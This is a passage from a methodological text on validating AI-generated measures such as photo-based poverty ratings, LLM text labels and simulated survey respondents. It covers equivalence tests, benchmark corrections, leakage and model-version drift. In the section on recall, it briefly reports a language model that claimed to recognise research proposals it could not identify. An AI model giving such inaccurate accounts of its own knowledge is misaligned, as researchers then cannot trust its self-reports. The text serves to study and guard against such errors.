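With b = 0.6, δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the uncorrected AI effect happens to equal the true effect of 0.50 SD, while the "corrected" one is 0.83 SD. The tin-roof effect was also more precisely estimated than the building-size effect, with a t-statistic of 6.7 against 2.8, so choosing a measure by statistical strength would have meant choosing the wrong one.

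The comparison by Huang and colleagues is too imprecise to support their description of the estimate from building size as very close to the survey's. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of −$131 has a standard error of about $189 and a 90 per cent confidence interval from −$442 to $180. The smallest margin that would pass an equivalence test is then $442, about 80 per cent of the survey's effect. Even a perfect correlation between the estimates would lower it only to about $375. The images also date from 2019, at least two years after the survey, so the true gain may have changed.

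### Labels from language models

Researchers who use language models to label texts face the same two errors, and b and γ differ across the many models and prompts they can choose from. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this choice changes a conclusion. They used 18 models and varying prompts to produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each result with the one from human labels.

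The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses, and the smallest models did so for half. Missed effects were more common than false ones, which is consistent with labelling errors shrinking the estimated effects. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5 per cent in detecting humour to over 65 per cent for some models in classifying ideology. The accuracy of the labels explained little of the variation in this risk, and the wording of the prompt explained less than 1 per cent. Agreement between human labellers did not predict the risk.

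A "wrong conclusion" here mostly means that the AI and human labels gave p-values on opposite sides of 0.05, and the error rate approached 70 per cent for hypotheses whose human-label p-value was close to 0.05. The 31 per cent figure therefore overstates how often the effects differ materially. The 18 models are also older than current ones, and the risk fell as models improved. The results on deliberate manipulation are harder to discount. By picking among the models and a few paraphrased prompts, a dishonest researcher could have produced a significant effect for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and reversed the sign of 68 per cent of the true differences.

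Random error in an AI measure only adds noise when the measure is the outcome, but it shrinks the coefficient when the measure is the explanatory variable. Duan and Pelger, in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, tested whether the tone of news about a company predicts its share price in the following month. They labelled the headlines with twelve combinations of model and prompt, whose accuracy against human labels ranged from 75 to 86 per cent. The resulting coefficients ranged from 0.083 to 0.226.

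### Simulated survey answers

Language models can also stand in for respondents. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small models use participants' profiles to predict the answers of 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment on climate messages. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies and a measure of action, each on a scale of 0 to 100. They compared the predictions with those of ordinary regressions fitted to human answers.

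| Average error (points) | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Effects of the messages | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The models were only 7 per cent worse than the regressions at predicting individuals, but their errors in estimating effects were twice as large. Under the error model, this can happen because most of the error in an individual answer is personal variation, which cancels when a researcher compares two large groups. If a model's errors average 25 points and it also overrates everyone who saw a message by 9 points, the average error among those people rises only to about 26 points, but the estimated effect is wrong by the full 9.

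Choosing a prompt by its individual fit could therefore make the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji tried two prompting methods on the control group, which is all a researcher would have before running an experiment. The method with the best individual fit, which gave the model answers from similar respondents, increased the error in the effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For one model's estimates of action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The other method, which prompted the model to reason through a psychological theory, reduced the error in eight of nine combinations, but a researcher choosing by fit would not have picked it.

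The slope b can also depend on the level of comparison. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used two small open models to simulate respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries on 42 questions. When the prompt gave only gender, age and birth year, the simulated country averages had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Naming the country raised it to 0.52. Within a country, individuals' simulated answers still had almost no relation to those of the real people, so b is near zero for any analysis at that level. On some questions the models ranked the countries backwards, because the prompt gave a numerical scale without saying which end meant what. This makes b negative, which reverses the sign of every effect. Even with the country named, a plain average of neighbouring countries' survey results came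 closer to the real levels than the models did.

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), four models predicted the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries, making some effects too small and others too large. After adjustment for personal characteristics, other countries differed from the United States by −2.1 to +1.0 points in the survey, and mostly by −0.5 to +0.5 in the predictions. The models also understated how much satisfaction rises with income. But they exaggerated the harm from unemployment and poor health, and three of the four predicted a strong benefit from education that barely appears in the survey data. Because the errors run in both directions, an analyst could not correct these predictions with one slope.

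### Correcting the effect with a benchmarked subsample

Suppose a researcher has the AI series for all N neighbourhoods and can afford to collect benchmark values for n of them, chosen at random. She estimates the effect with the AI series in the full sample, regresses the gap between the two series on the explanatory variable in the subsample to get θ̂, and subtracts:

corrected effect = δ̂_AI (full sample) − θ̂ (subsample).

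The subsample is random, so θ̂ estimates the difference in the whole city, whether it comes from shrinkage, from differential error or from both. She needs no model of how the AI goes wrong. Since θ̂ is itself a difference between two effects, the same number is also

δ̂_benchmark (subsample) + δ̂_AI (full sample) − δ̂_AI (subsample).

In this form the benchmark supplies the estimate, and the AI series adjusts it for the chance that the subsample is unusual.

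Statisticians have used such corrections in surveys for decades. The version best known in machine learning is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. Egami and colleagues' design-based supervised learning applies the idea to text labels and regressions by building a corrected outcome for every unit,

Y_AI + (R/π)(Y − Y_AI),

where R is 1 if the unit has a benchmark value and 0 otherwise, and π is its chance of being chosen. If one neighbourhood in five has a survey value, a neighbourhood with 30 per cent poverty in the survey and 24 in the AI series gets 24 + 5 × 6 = 54. Neighbourhoods without a survey value keep their AI value. Single values look absurd, but they are right on average, and the researcher can run her usual regression on them with robust standard errors.

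*Measurement with Validation Samples* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) shows that methods such as prediction-powered inference (PPI) and design-based supervised learning treat the benchmark as a variable with missing values. The original PPI requires every unit to have the same chance of selection. Design-based supervised learning allows the chance to vary if the researcher knows it, so she can survey more of the neighbourhoods that lost a job centre. If she tunes the prompt on the same units that she uses for the correction, the errors there will be smaller than elsewhere and the correction will be too weak.

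The econometric framework of Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan uses the same correction and adds a condition on training data. As Hansen (2026) summarises it in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, researchers should estimate relationships with a language model's output only if the model's training data do not overlap with the data under study, and only after using human labels to account for the model's errors. If the data overlap, a model that labels the tone of old financial news may have been trained on text that reports what happened to the share price, which can also cause differential error.

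### Variance and an example

Let p be the share of neighbourhoods that lost a job centre, σ_Y the standard deviation of the benchmark within each of the two groups, and σ_gap that of the gap between the series. If the subsample has the same share p, the variance of the corrected effect is

[σ_Y²/N + σ_gap²(1/n − 1/N)] / [p(1 − p)].

The σ_Y² term is the variance she would have with benchmark values everywhere, and the σ_gap² term is the variance added by not having them. The second term is zero if the AI series is perfect or if n equals N. In Phoenix the survey covers every block group, so the correction would return the survey's own effect. The AI series could add information only in places or years that the survey does not cover.

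In a hypothetical study of 2,000 neighbourhoods, half lost a job centre, and benchmark values are available for a random 400. The true effect is 0.5 SD, with σ_Y equal to 1. The AI series has a slope of 0.6, no differential error and an R² of 0.6 within groups, which makes σ_gap² equal to 0.4. In the subsample, the AI effect is 0.33 and the benchmark effect is 0.52, so θ̂ is 0.33 − 0.52 = −0.19. The AI effect in the full sample is 0.30, and subtracting θ̂ gives a corrected effect of 0.30 + 0.19 = 0.49.

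| Method | Estimate (SD) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI series, 2,000 neighbourhoods | 0.30 | 0.035 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Benchmark, 400 neighbourhoods | 0.52 | 0.100 | 0.32 to 0.72 |
| Corrected | 0.49 | 0.072 | 0.35 to 0.63 |
| Benchmark everywhere (not available) | 0.50 | 0.045 | 0.41 to 0.59 |

The AI series alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval misses the true effect. The corrected estimate is as precise as a survey of about 770 neighbourhoods, so the photographs add as much precision as surveying 370 more neighbourhoods. The equivalent survey size would be about 1,430 if the AI series had an R² of 0.9, and about 530 if it had an R² of 0.3. Each additional neighbourhood photographed adds less precision than the one before. With an R² of 0.6 and 400 surveyed neighbourhoods, the equivalent survey size cannot exceed 1,000, however many neighbourhoods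 are photographed.

If the gap between the AI measure and the benchmark varies more than the benchmark does, the corrected estimate is less precise than one that ignores the AI measure. Duan and Pelger avoid this by multiplying the AI part of the estimate by a weight, which falls to zero when the AI output is useless. In their simulations, giving every AI model equal weight regardless of quality produced intervals about three to four times as wide as those from human labels alone. With estimated weights, and more human labels for the units on which the models disagreed, the intervals were about 30 per cent shorter than with human labels alone in two of three settings. In the third, where the models failed only on unusual inputs, the intervals contained the truth 88 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent.

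They also applied the method to the news data, with human labels for 5 per cent of the observations. Human labels alone gave a coefficient of 0.56 with an interval 1.18 wide. The corrected estimate was 0.31, with an interval half as wide, from 0.01 to 0.61. All twelve uncorrected estimates lie inside the corrected interval, so the regression alone is weak evidence that they were too small. The human labels are more direct evidence, because they show how much noise the AI labels contain.

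### What the correction costs

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of combining human and AI labels. Methods such as design-based supervised learning reduced false positives to the nominal rate, but they raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels alone, the false-positive rate was around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers pooled human and AI labels without a correction. Even with 1,000 human labels, about 20 per cent of the conclusions were wrong.

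Corrected estimates miss more true effects than uncorrected AI labels do, but much of the power of uncorrected labels comes from confidence intervals that leave out the labelling error. In the example city, when the true effect is 0.15 SD, the uncorrected AI series is significant about 74 per cent of the time, although its estimate of the effect is only 0.09 SD. The corrected estimate is significant about 55 per cent of the time, and the estimate from the 400 survey values alone 32 per cent. When there is no true effect but the differential error is 0.07 SD, the uncorrected series is significant about half the time, and the corrected estimate 5 per cent of the time.

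Correcting for these errors also costs money. Pettersson and colleagues note that the household surveys behind their maps cost millions of dollars and that cuts to US foreign aid make new rounds unlikely. Human labels for texts are much cheaper, so there is less excuse for analyzing documents without them.

### Correcting or certifying

A researcher with 400 benchmark values could use them for an equivalence test instead, and analyse the AI series without correction if it passes. In the example city, the standard error of θ̂ is 0.063, so with a margin of 0.15 SD, an AI series with no true difference in effects would pass only 53 per cent of the time. Even if it passes, the difference could be almost as large as the margin. An interval for the effect that allows for this must extend 0.22 on each side, which is the usual 0.07 plus the margin of 0.15. The corrected interval extends 0.14 on each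 side, and an interval from the survey values alone extends 0.20.

In general, an equivalence test with at least 80 per cent power needs a margin of 2.93 standard errors of θ̂, whereas the correction widens the interval by at most 1.96 standard errors. For a single analysis with a random subsample, correcting is therefore better than certifying the series as equivalent. Correction also gives a usable estimate when the series would fail the test, as the one in the example does, with a 90 per cent interval for θ from −0.29 to −0.09.

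Certification is useful when the people who analyse the series have no benchmark values, as with a published map of wealth. But the publisher could help them more by releasing the benchmark values for a random subsample along with the map. Each user could then correct her own regression, since the same subsample works for any explanatory variable that varies enough within it. Such a subsample is of little help in studying rare policies, because a one-in-five sample of a city with 27 treated areas would contain only about five of them.

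Duan and Pelger describe the most common practice as reporting the agreement rate and then running the uncorrected regression. This leaves the benchmark values out of the estimate.

### When there is no random subsample

Often the only benchmark values come from another region or an earlier year. The researcher then has to assume that some aspect of the relationship between the AI measure and the true value is the same there as in the study sample. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, distinguish two such assumptions. Under measurement stability, places with the same true value get the same AI values in both samples, apart from chance. Under outcome stability, places with the same AI value have the same true value on average in both samples.

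The two sound alike but give different answers. Suppose a model labels neighbourhoods as poor or not, and that in both regions it labels 80 per cent of the poor ones and 20 per cent of the others as poor. In the region with survey data, half the neighbourhoods are poor, so 80 per cent of those with the label really are. In the region under study only 20 per cent are poor, and the model labels 32 per cent as poor. Under measurement stability, which is true here, the estimate is

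(0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.20.

A researcher who assumed outcome stability would apply the other region's poverty rates for neighbourhoods with and without the label and get 0.32 × 0.80 + 0.68 × 0.20 = 0.39, almost double the true share. The divisor of 0.60 is the slope b for a yes-or-no label. If closures raise the share of neighbourhoods with the label by 12 points, they raise the share that are poor by 12 / 0.60 = 20 points.

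Dell and Rambachan prove that measurement stability and outcome stability can both hold only if the two regions have the same share of poor neighbourhoods or the labels are perfect. They advise choosing between the two assumptions based on the direction of causation. A burnt field changes the light that reaches a satellite, and this physical process should work the same way elsewhere, so measurement stability is plausible. Phone records only help to predict a household's income, so outcome stability is the better starting point.

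Rambachan and colleagues' method relies on measurement stability. It needs no outcome data from the experiment, but if the policy does not vary in the labelled sample, the method also requires that the policy affects the image only through the outcome, so that γ is zero. Researchers can partly test this requirement, because if it holds, different features of the image should give the same effect. In Kenya, building size and tin roofs would have failed such a test. Rambachan and colleagues also show that PPI is biased when the correction comes from a different population. With a slope of 0.6, a true effect of 0.5 and an effect of 0.1 in the other population, PPI gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 instead of 0.5.

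A slope estimated in one region may not hold in another. Dell and Rambachan cite a test of satellite predictions for 115 social and environmental variables, in which the median R² fell from 0.44 to 0.22 when the training areas were far from the test areas. In their own exercise, a model of living standards trained in Kenya lost about 80 per cent of its predictive value in another country. When R² falls, the slope b usually falls too, so dividing by the old slope corrects too little.

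Different AI models do not make errors independently. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. Some researchers hope to detect errors without a benchmark by looking for disagreements between models, but models that agree may be making the same mistake. Hansen proposes a different check for texts, in which a model writes new passages from the label alone and the researcher tests whether they resemble the original. This can expose labels that miss what a text is about, but it does not estimate θ.

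Without a benchmark, researchers can still bound the effect. Dell and Rambachan describe a method that takes the models' accuracy and shared errors on public tests, allows both to be somewhat worse in the new task, and calculates the range of effects that remain possible. Researchers can then report how much worse the models would have to perform to change their conclusion.

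## What a passed test does and does not establish

A passed equivalence test applies to one benchmark, one place, one explanatory variable and one version of the model. Worthless measures sometimes pass, so a pass does not by itself show that a measure is useful.

### A measure that always reports no effect

Imagine a program that ignores the photographs and gives every neighbourhood the same poverty rating. Whatever policy a researcher studies, the estimated effect is exactly zero. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, a 2026 paper on language models that simulate survey respondents, introduces such a stand-in as the "zero reference". Its difference from the benchmark is the benchmark effect with the sign reversed, and the only uncertainty is the benchmark's own standard error, s. It therefore passes the equivalence test whenever

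|δ̂_benchmark| + 1.645 s < Δ.

The left side is the zero-reference threshold. It does not depend on the AI model, so a researcher can calculate it before rating any photographs. If the benchmark effect is 0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.03, the threshold is 0.10, so a program that ignores its input passes at a margin of 0.15. An AI measure that passes the same test agrees with the benchmark to within 0.15 SD, but passing is not evidence that the measure would have detected an effect if there had been one.

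A second limit applies when the benchmark and the AI results come from separate samples, such as real and simulated survey respondents. The standard error of the difference is then at least s, so no model can pass at a margin below 1.645 s. For an experiment with two equal groups, lowering this floor to 0.10 SD takes about 540 people per group. The floor does not apply when both series describe the same neighbourhoods, because the correlation between the two estimates can make their difference more precise than either estimate.

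With separate samples, the test can distinguish a good simulation from the zero reference only at margins between the floor and the threshold. In one experiment with 70 human discussion groups per condition, an AI facilitator raised the number of facts that groups shared by 2.9, with a standard error of 0.81. The useful margins therefore run from 1.33 to 4.23 facts. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulated the groups, the effect was 1.02 facts and the smallest passing margin was 3.28. Sonnet passes where the zero reference fails only at margins wider than the human effect.

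### How often the zero reference passes

The researchers applied the check to an archive of 70 US survey experiments whose results GPT-4 had predicted. The predictions correlated with the human effects at 0.81. Of the 156 comparisons that the original teams had hypothesised about, GPT-4's predictions passed on 58 at a margin of ±0.20 SD. The last column of the table gives the number of passes expected in a simulation with GPT-4's random noise but no true effect.

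| Comparisons | Number | GPT-4 passes | Expected passes with no true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reference passes | 72 | 42 | 59.8 |
| Zero reference fails | 84 | 16 | 1.6 |
| All | 156 | 58 | 61.4 |

GPT-4 passed slightly fewer comparisons than a simulation that responds to nothing, and clearly fewer than the zero reference. The evidence in its favour is in the middle row, where it passed 16 comparisons when one or two were expected. Its predictions were probably too large for the experiments with small effects, since multiplying them by a slope estimated from the other experiments raised its total passes from 58 to 76. The researchers chose the margin for this archive after the data existed, but GPT-4 stayed well ahead in the middle row in every variant of the analysis they tried.

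They also ran a registered test with Sonnet on two experiments about climate change. Participants read how many other people support climate action and then answered questions about their own intentions. For each participant, Sonnet received that person's earlier answers and responded in their place. The equivalence margin was ±0.10 SD.

| Outcome | Human effect (SD) | Sonnet's effect (SD) | Zero-reference threshold | Sonnet passes |
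|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to speak out, US | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.053 | yes |
| Intention to discuss climate change, 11 countries | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.080 | yes |
| Belief about what others think, US | 0.351 | 0.065 | about 0.40 | no |

The human results were public when the researchers registered the margin, so anyone could have worked out that the zero reference would pass on intentions. Two smaller models, Qwen and Gemma, also passed on the US intentions, although both estimated negative effects. The message mainly changed people's beliefs about others, and Sonnet's effect on those beliefs was less than a fifth of the human one. Sonnet's simulated participants did, like the human ones, revise their beliefs more if they had underestimated others' support by more. Testing only intentions would have missed how much smaller Sonnet's effect on beliefs was.

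### When a validation is informative

The zero reference leads to a rule that a researcher can apply once the benchmark effect and its standard error are known.

1. If the margin is above the zero-reference threshold, a pass shows only that both effects are small. The researcher needs a narrower margin or an explanatory variable with a larger benchmark effect.
2. If the margin is below the threshold but above the benchmark effect, the zero reference fails only because the benchmark is imprecise, and an unresponsive simulation can pass by luck. In an example from the paper, with a benchmark effect of 0.118, a standard error of 0.05 and a margin of 0.20, this happens 43 per cent of the time. The researcher should also require the AI series to show a significant effect of its own in the benchmark's direction.
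3. If the margin is below the true benchmark effect, a measure that always reports zero is wrong by more than the margin, and the test's 5 per cent error rate applies to it. The study must still be precise enough for a good measure to pass.

Setting the margin as a share of the benchmark effect, such as 80 to 125 per cent, prevents an effect of zero from counting as equivalent to a positive benchmark effect, because zero is always outside that range.

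In Phoenix, the zero reference, a measure that always reports zero, understates the unadjusted poverty gap between redlined and ideal areas by the full 2.05 SD. It understates the adjusted effect by only 0.35 SD, while GPT-4o overstates that effect by 0.33 SD.

### Random error in the benchmark

All these calculations treat the benchmark as the truth, but a survey also has errors. If these errors are random, they cancel on average between neighbourhoods that lost a job centre and those that did not. The estimate of θ is then unbiased, but its confidence interval is wider.

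American Community Survey estimates have large errors for small areas. Spielman and Folch (2015), in *Reducing Uncertainty in the American Community Survey through Data-Driven Regionalization*, calculated that the survey collected an average of 11 completed questionnaires per block group in 2012, or about 55 over five years. The five-year average was 135 for census tracts, which contain several block groups. In about half of all tracts, the margin of error for the number of poor residents was at least 50 per cent of the estimate.

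The National Research Council's *Realizing the Potential of the American Community Survey* (2015) gives a median tract poverty rate of 12.6 per cent, with a median margin of error of 5.8 points. A block group with the same poverty rate would have a margin of about 9 points because its sample is smaller. Sampling error is largest for percentages near 50, so at the 62 per cent average of the redlined areas in Phoenix, the margin would be about 13 points, or a standard error of 8. These figures are rough, but they are consistent with a warning in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Limitations and Caveats Using EJScreen* that a block group with an estimated 30 per cent of low-income residents might really have 20 or 40 per cent.

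The pandemic made the survey less precise. According to the Census Bureau's *Increased Margins of Error in the 5-Year Estimates*, interviewers collected only two thirds of the usual responses in 2020, and relative standard errors in the 2016–2020 file rose by 15 to 20 per cent. The Bureau published that file under a waiver because it failed the Bureau's precision standard. The Bureau expects similar effects in later files that include 2020, such as the one used in Phoenix. *Pharmacy deserts and health inequities in St. Louis City* used tract-level poverty rates from the 2023 release because block-group estimates are less certain.

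If the gap between an AI series and true poverty has a standard deviation of 10 points across neighbourhoods, sampling error of 8 points in the survey raises the standard deviation of the measured gap to 12.8. The study then needs 64 per cent more neighbourhoods for the same precision, and a good AI measure may fail the test only because the survey is noisy.

Standardising the two measures separately turns this random error into bias, because noise in the benchmark raises its standard deviation and so shrinks its standardised effect. Survey poverty in Phoenix has a standard deviation of about 23.7 points. If the sampling error were 8 points, the true rates would have a standard deviation of about 22.3, and the gap between redlined and ideal areas would be 2.17 SD instead of 2.05, close to GPT-4o's estimate of 2.16. Sampling error could therefore account for all of GPT-4o's apparent overstatement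 of the unadjusted poverty gap.

### Errors the two measures share

Errors in the benchmark that are related to the explanatory variable bias θ, unless the AI measure makes the same errors. Suppose job-centre closures raised poverty by 8 points, but the survey shows a rise of 5 because the poorest households in the affected neighbourhoods rarely answer surveys. A model trained to predict the survey's figures from photographs will tend to show about 5 as well. The estimated difference is then close to zero, so the test passes even though both approaches miss 3 points of the effect. More data would make the test more likely to pass without correcting this error.

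This risk is greatest when the benchmark and the AI measure come from similar processes. The tree canopy benchmark in Phoenix is a Google product. *Creating new tree shade with the power of AI and aerial imagery* explains that planes take colour and near-infrared photographs in spring, summer and autumn, and Google compares images from different angles to produce a height map. An AI model trained to detect trees then scans the images and maps canopy density. Google launched the tool in Los Angeles and planned to extend it to more than 100 cities (Alcantara, 2021, *How 5 cities plan to use Tree Canopy to fight climate change*).

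The canopy comparison in Phoenix is therefore a comparison between two AI models, one using aerial images and the other street-level images. When their effects differ by 0.35 SD, the test cannot show which one is wrong. The prompt for GPT-4o counted palms and large shrubs as canopy, so the two models may be using different definitions of a tree. Resolving this would require measuring the trees on the ground in a random sample of block groups. Google presents its tool as a way for cities to avoid such surveys, which are slow and often cover only trees in public spaces.

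### Recall instead of measurement

Many websites publish poverty rates for American neighbourhoods, so a language model's training data may include them. If the model can identify where a photograph was taken, it might reproduce the published rate instead of estimating poverty from the image. A test against that same rate would then measure the model's memory, a problem researchers call leakage.

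Suppose a model's rating is 70 per cent a memorised published figure and 30 per cent a judgement from the photograph, and that the judgement captures only 0.4 of any real difference. The combined slope is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. If the true effect is 0.5 SD, the AI series understates it by 0.09 SD and could pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.15 SD. In a country without published neighbourhood statistics, where such ratings are most needed, the rating depends on the photograph alone, so the slope is 0.4 and the series understates the same effect by 0.30 SD.

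Some designs make leakage less likely. In Phoenix, GPT-4o estimated poverty from its own earlier lists, without the photograph or an address, so a remembered rate could have influenced the answer only through those lists. If a prompt does include the image or the place name, a researcher can run three checks:

- Ask for the poverty rate from the place name alone. If the answers match the benchmark almost as well as the photograph ratings do, the photographs add little.
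- Pair photographs of one neighbourhood with the name of another, and see whether the ratings follow the name or the picture.
- Use benchmark values published after the model's training ended. This helps less with the American Community Survey, whose consecutive files overlap.

A model can recognise a study without remembering its results. In the climate experiments, Sonnet recognised the US study in all 20 attempts but never reproduced the published level of support when asked for it directly. Researchers also cannot rely on a model's own account of whether it recognises a study. Zhang and Yang tested language models as judges of research proposals and found that, 36 per cent of the time, Gemma 3 claimed to recognise a proposal it could not identify.

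### Using the measure in new places and for new questions

Howell and colleagues studied one metropolitan area, Phoenix, in one year, partly to limit the cost of running the model, and they say that other cities and policies need further testing. They suggest using the method where data are poor and between statistical releases. Those settings have no benchmark to check it against, so the user has to assume that the Phoenix result also holds there.

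The slope and the differential error that make up θ can both change with the setting. A model that has learned American signs of poverty may misread a city where well-off families live behind walls and window bars. The explanatory variable matters as much as the place. If a city pays owners in poor districts to repaint their façades, ratings based on photographs will show poverty falling there even if nobody's income has changed. An earlier pass with redlining as the explanatory variable does not rule out this error.

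Howell and colleagues compared neighbourhoods in 2023, so their results apply to differences between places and not to change over time. If a training programme cuts the poverty rate by 5 percentage points in two years, the façades and parked cars may look much the same. An AI series that captures 80 per cent of the differences between neighbourhoods might capture only 10 per cent of that change and show a fall of half a point.

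Agreement on one outcome or property does not establish agreement on others. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) had four language models answer questions about AI in place of real respondents to a European Union survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the smallest errors for individuals, but other models sometimes matched the spread of the real answers more closely. Several models put age and education groups in roughly the right order on general attitudes to AI, but attitudes to specific uses at work were much harder to reproduce. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues recommend testing the property that the planned analysis depends on, and decline to combine the results into one score.

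Several validations in different places are better evidence than one, but only if the researcher looks at how much they vary. Suppose an AI series has been tested in six cities, each large enough that sampling error is negligible. The values of θ average −0.03 SD with a standard deviation of 0.08. The 90 per cent interval for the average runs from −0.10 to 0.04, inside a margin of ±0.15. But the user needs to know about the seventh city, and the 90 per cent prediction interval for a single new city is

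−0.03 ± 2.015 × 0.08 × √(1 + 1/6),

or −0.20 to 0.14. The series passes on average, but its error in the next city could well exceed the margin. Testing more cities hardly helps, because the interval would still run from −0.16 to 0.10 with an unlimited number. The only remedy is a model whose errors vary less from city to city. Even then, the calculation assumes that the new city resembles the others, which is doubtful if all six are rich and the seventh is poor.

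Researchers can gather further evidence in the new place. Official figures often exist for whole districts, so they can at least check whether the AI series gets district averages right. They can also check that the series reproduces a relationship already well established there, and that it shows no effect for invented job-centre closures assigned at random. The best evidence is a small local survey, which they can also use to correct the estimated effect.

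### Chains of validations

If an AI series that has passed becomes the benchmark for the next one, because it covers more places and costs less than a survey, small losses of accuracy can add up from test to test. Drug researchers call the same problem biocreep. A drug slightly worse than the established one passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the comparator for the next drug. After several rounds, doctors may be using a drug that works no better than a placebo, even though every trial succeeded.

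AI measures are prone to accumulating losses when each new model is tested only against its predecessor, because predictions shrink towards the average and the errors at each step point in the same direction. Suppose the benchmark effect is 0.50 SD, the first model learns from the benchmark, and each later model learns from the previous model's output. If each model keeps 90 per cent of the differences, the effects from five successive models are 0.45, 0.41, 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30 SD. No step loses more than 0.05 SD, so with a standard error of 0.02 each model would almost always pass against its predecessor at a margin of 0.15. By the fourth model, the total loss is 0.17 SD, more than the margin.

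A series can pass an equivalence test against another series that passed against the survey, yet not be shown equivalent to the survey itself. Suppose series A has an estimated difference of −0.05 SD from the survey, and series B has one of −0.05 SD from series A, each with a standard error of 0.04. Both pass at a margin of 0.15 SD. The estimated difference between series B and the survey is −0.10 SD. If the two studies are independent, its standard error is 0.057 and its 90 per cent interval runs from −0.19 to −0.01, beyond the margin. To avoid this accumulation of small differences, known as biocreep, researchers should test every new measure against the original benchmark.

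Agreement among AI models is a poor substitute for agreement with a benchmark. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, asked 47 people to rate how closely ten chatbots' answers to 62 questions matched expert answers. ("Drift" here means distance from the expert answer, not change over time.) Eight chatbots passed equivalence tests against one another at a margin of 5 percentage points, but each deviated from the expert answers by 78 to 81 per cent on average. The other two, Claude and Gemini, had similar average deviations of 47 and 49 per cent, but their deviations on individual questions were almost uncorrelated.

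### New model versions

Companies regularly replace their models, and passing the test with one version does not establish that the next would pass. Zhang and Yang had older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The table shows their results for the main pool of proposals. Kendall's τ measures how similarly two versions rank the proposals, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

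| Replacement | Change in average score | Kendall's τ | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Rescoring the proposals with the same version also changed some ranks, but the share of the top group that changed was 12 to 35 percentage points higher with the new versions.

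Most of Qwen's shift was uniform, which does not bias an estimated effect if one version rates every neighbourhood. But if a team rates the neighbourhoods with closed job centres first and the others after an upgrade, the shift becomes differential error and moves the estimated effect by 0.33 SD. Gemma's average change was small, but its new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third, which widened the gap between them by 1.23 SD. If a poverty measure changed in this way, estimated effects would be much larger.

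The new Mistral version gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, so it is almost a zero reference. It would therefore pass an equivalence test against any benchmark effect well below the margin. Reading its explanations would not have exposed the fault, because it still wrote specific comments on each proposal.

Zhang and Yang propose scoring a fixed set of items, about 200 calls in all, before a new version goes into use. The team should reject the version if its scores bunch on one value, score everything again if the ranking has changed, and recalibrate if only the average has moved. The rule gave a sensible diagnosis for both of the further replacements they tried it on. Its estimate of the size of the shift was less reliable. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the fixed set but 0.73 SD stricter on the main pool. The audit also does not use the explanatory variable,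 so it cannot replace a new estimate of θ.

A researcher who keeps the original images, prompts and benchmark values can repeat the equivalence test whenever the model changes. But Qwen 3.5 recognised 12 per cent of the proposals, and Qwen 3.6 recognised 29 per cent. If later versions have also seen more of the published statistics, they may pass the test more easily without reading photographs any better.
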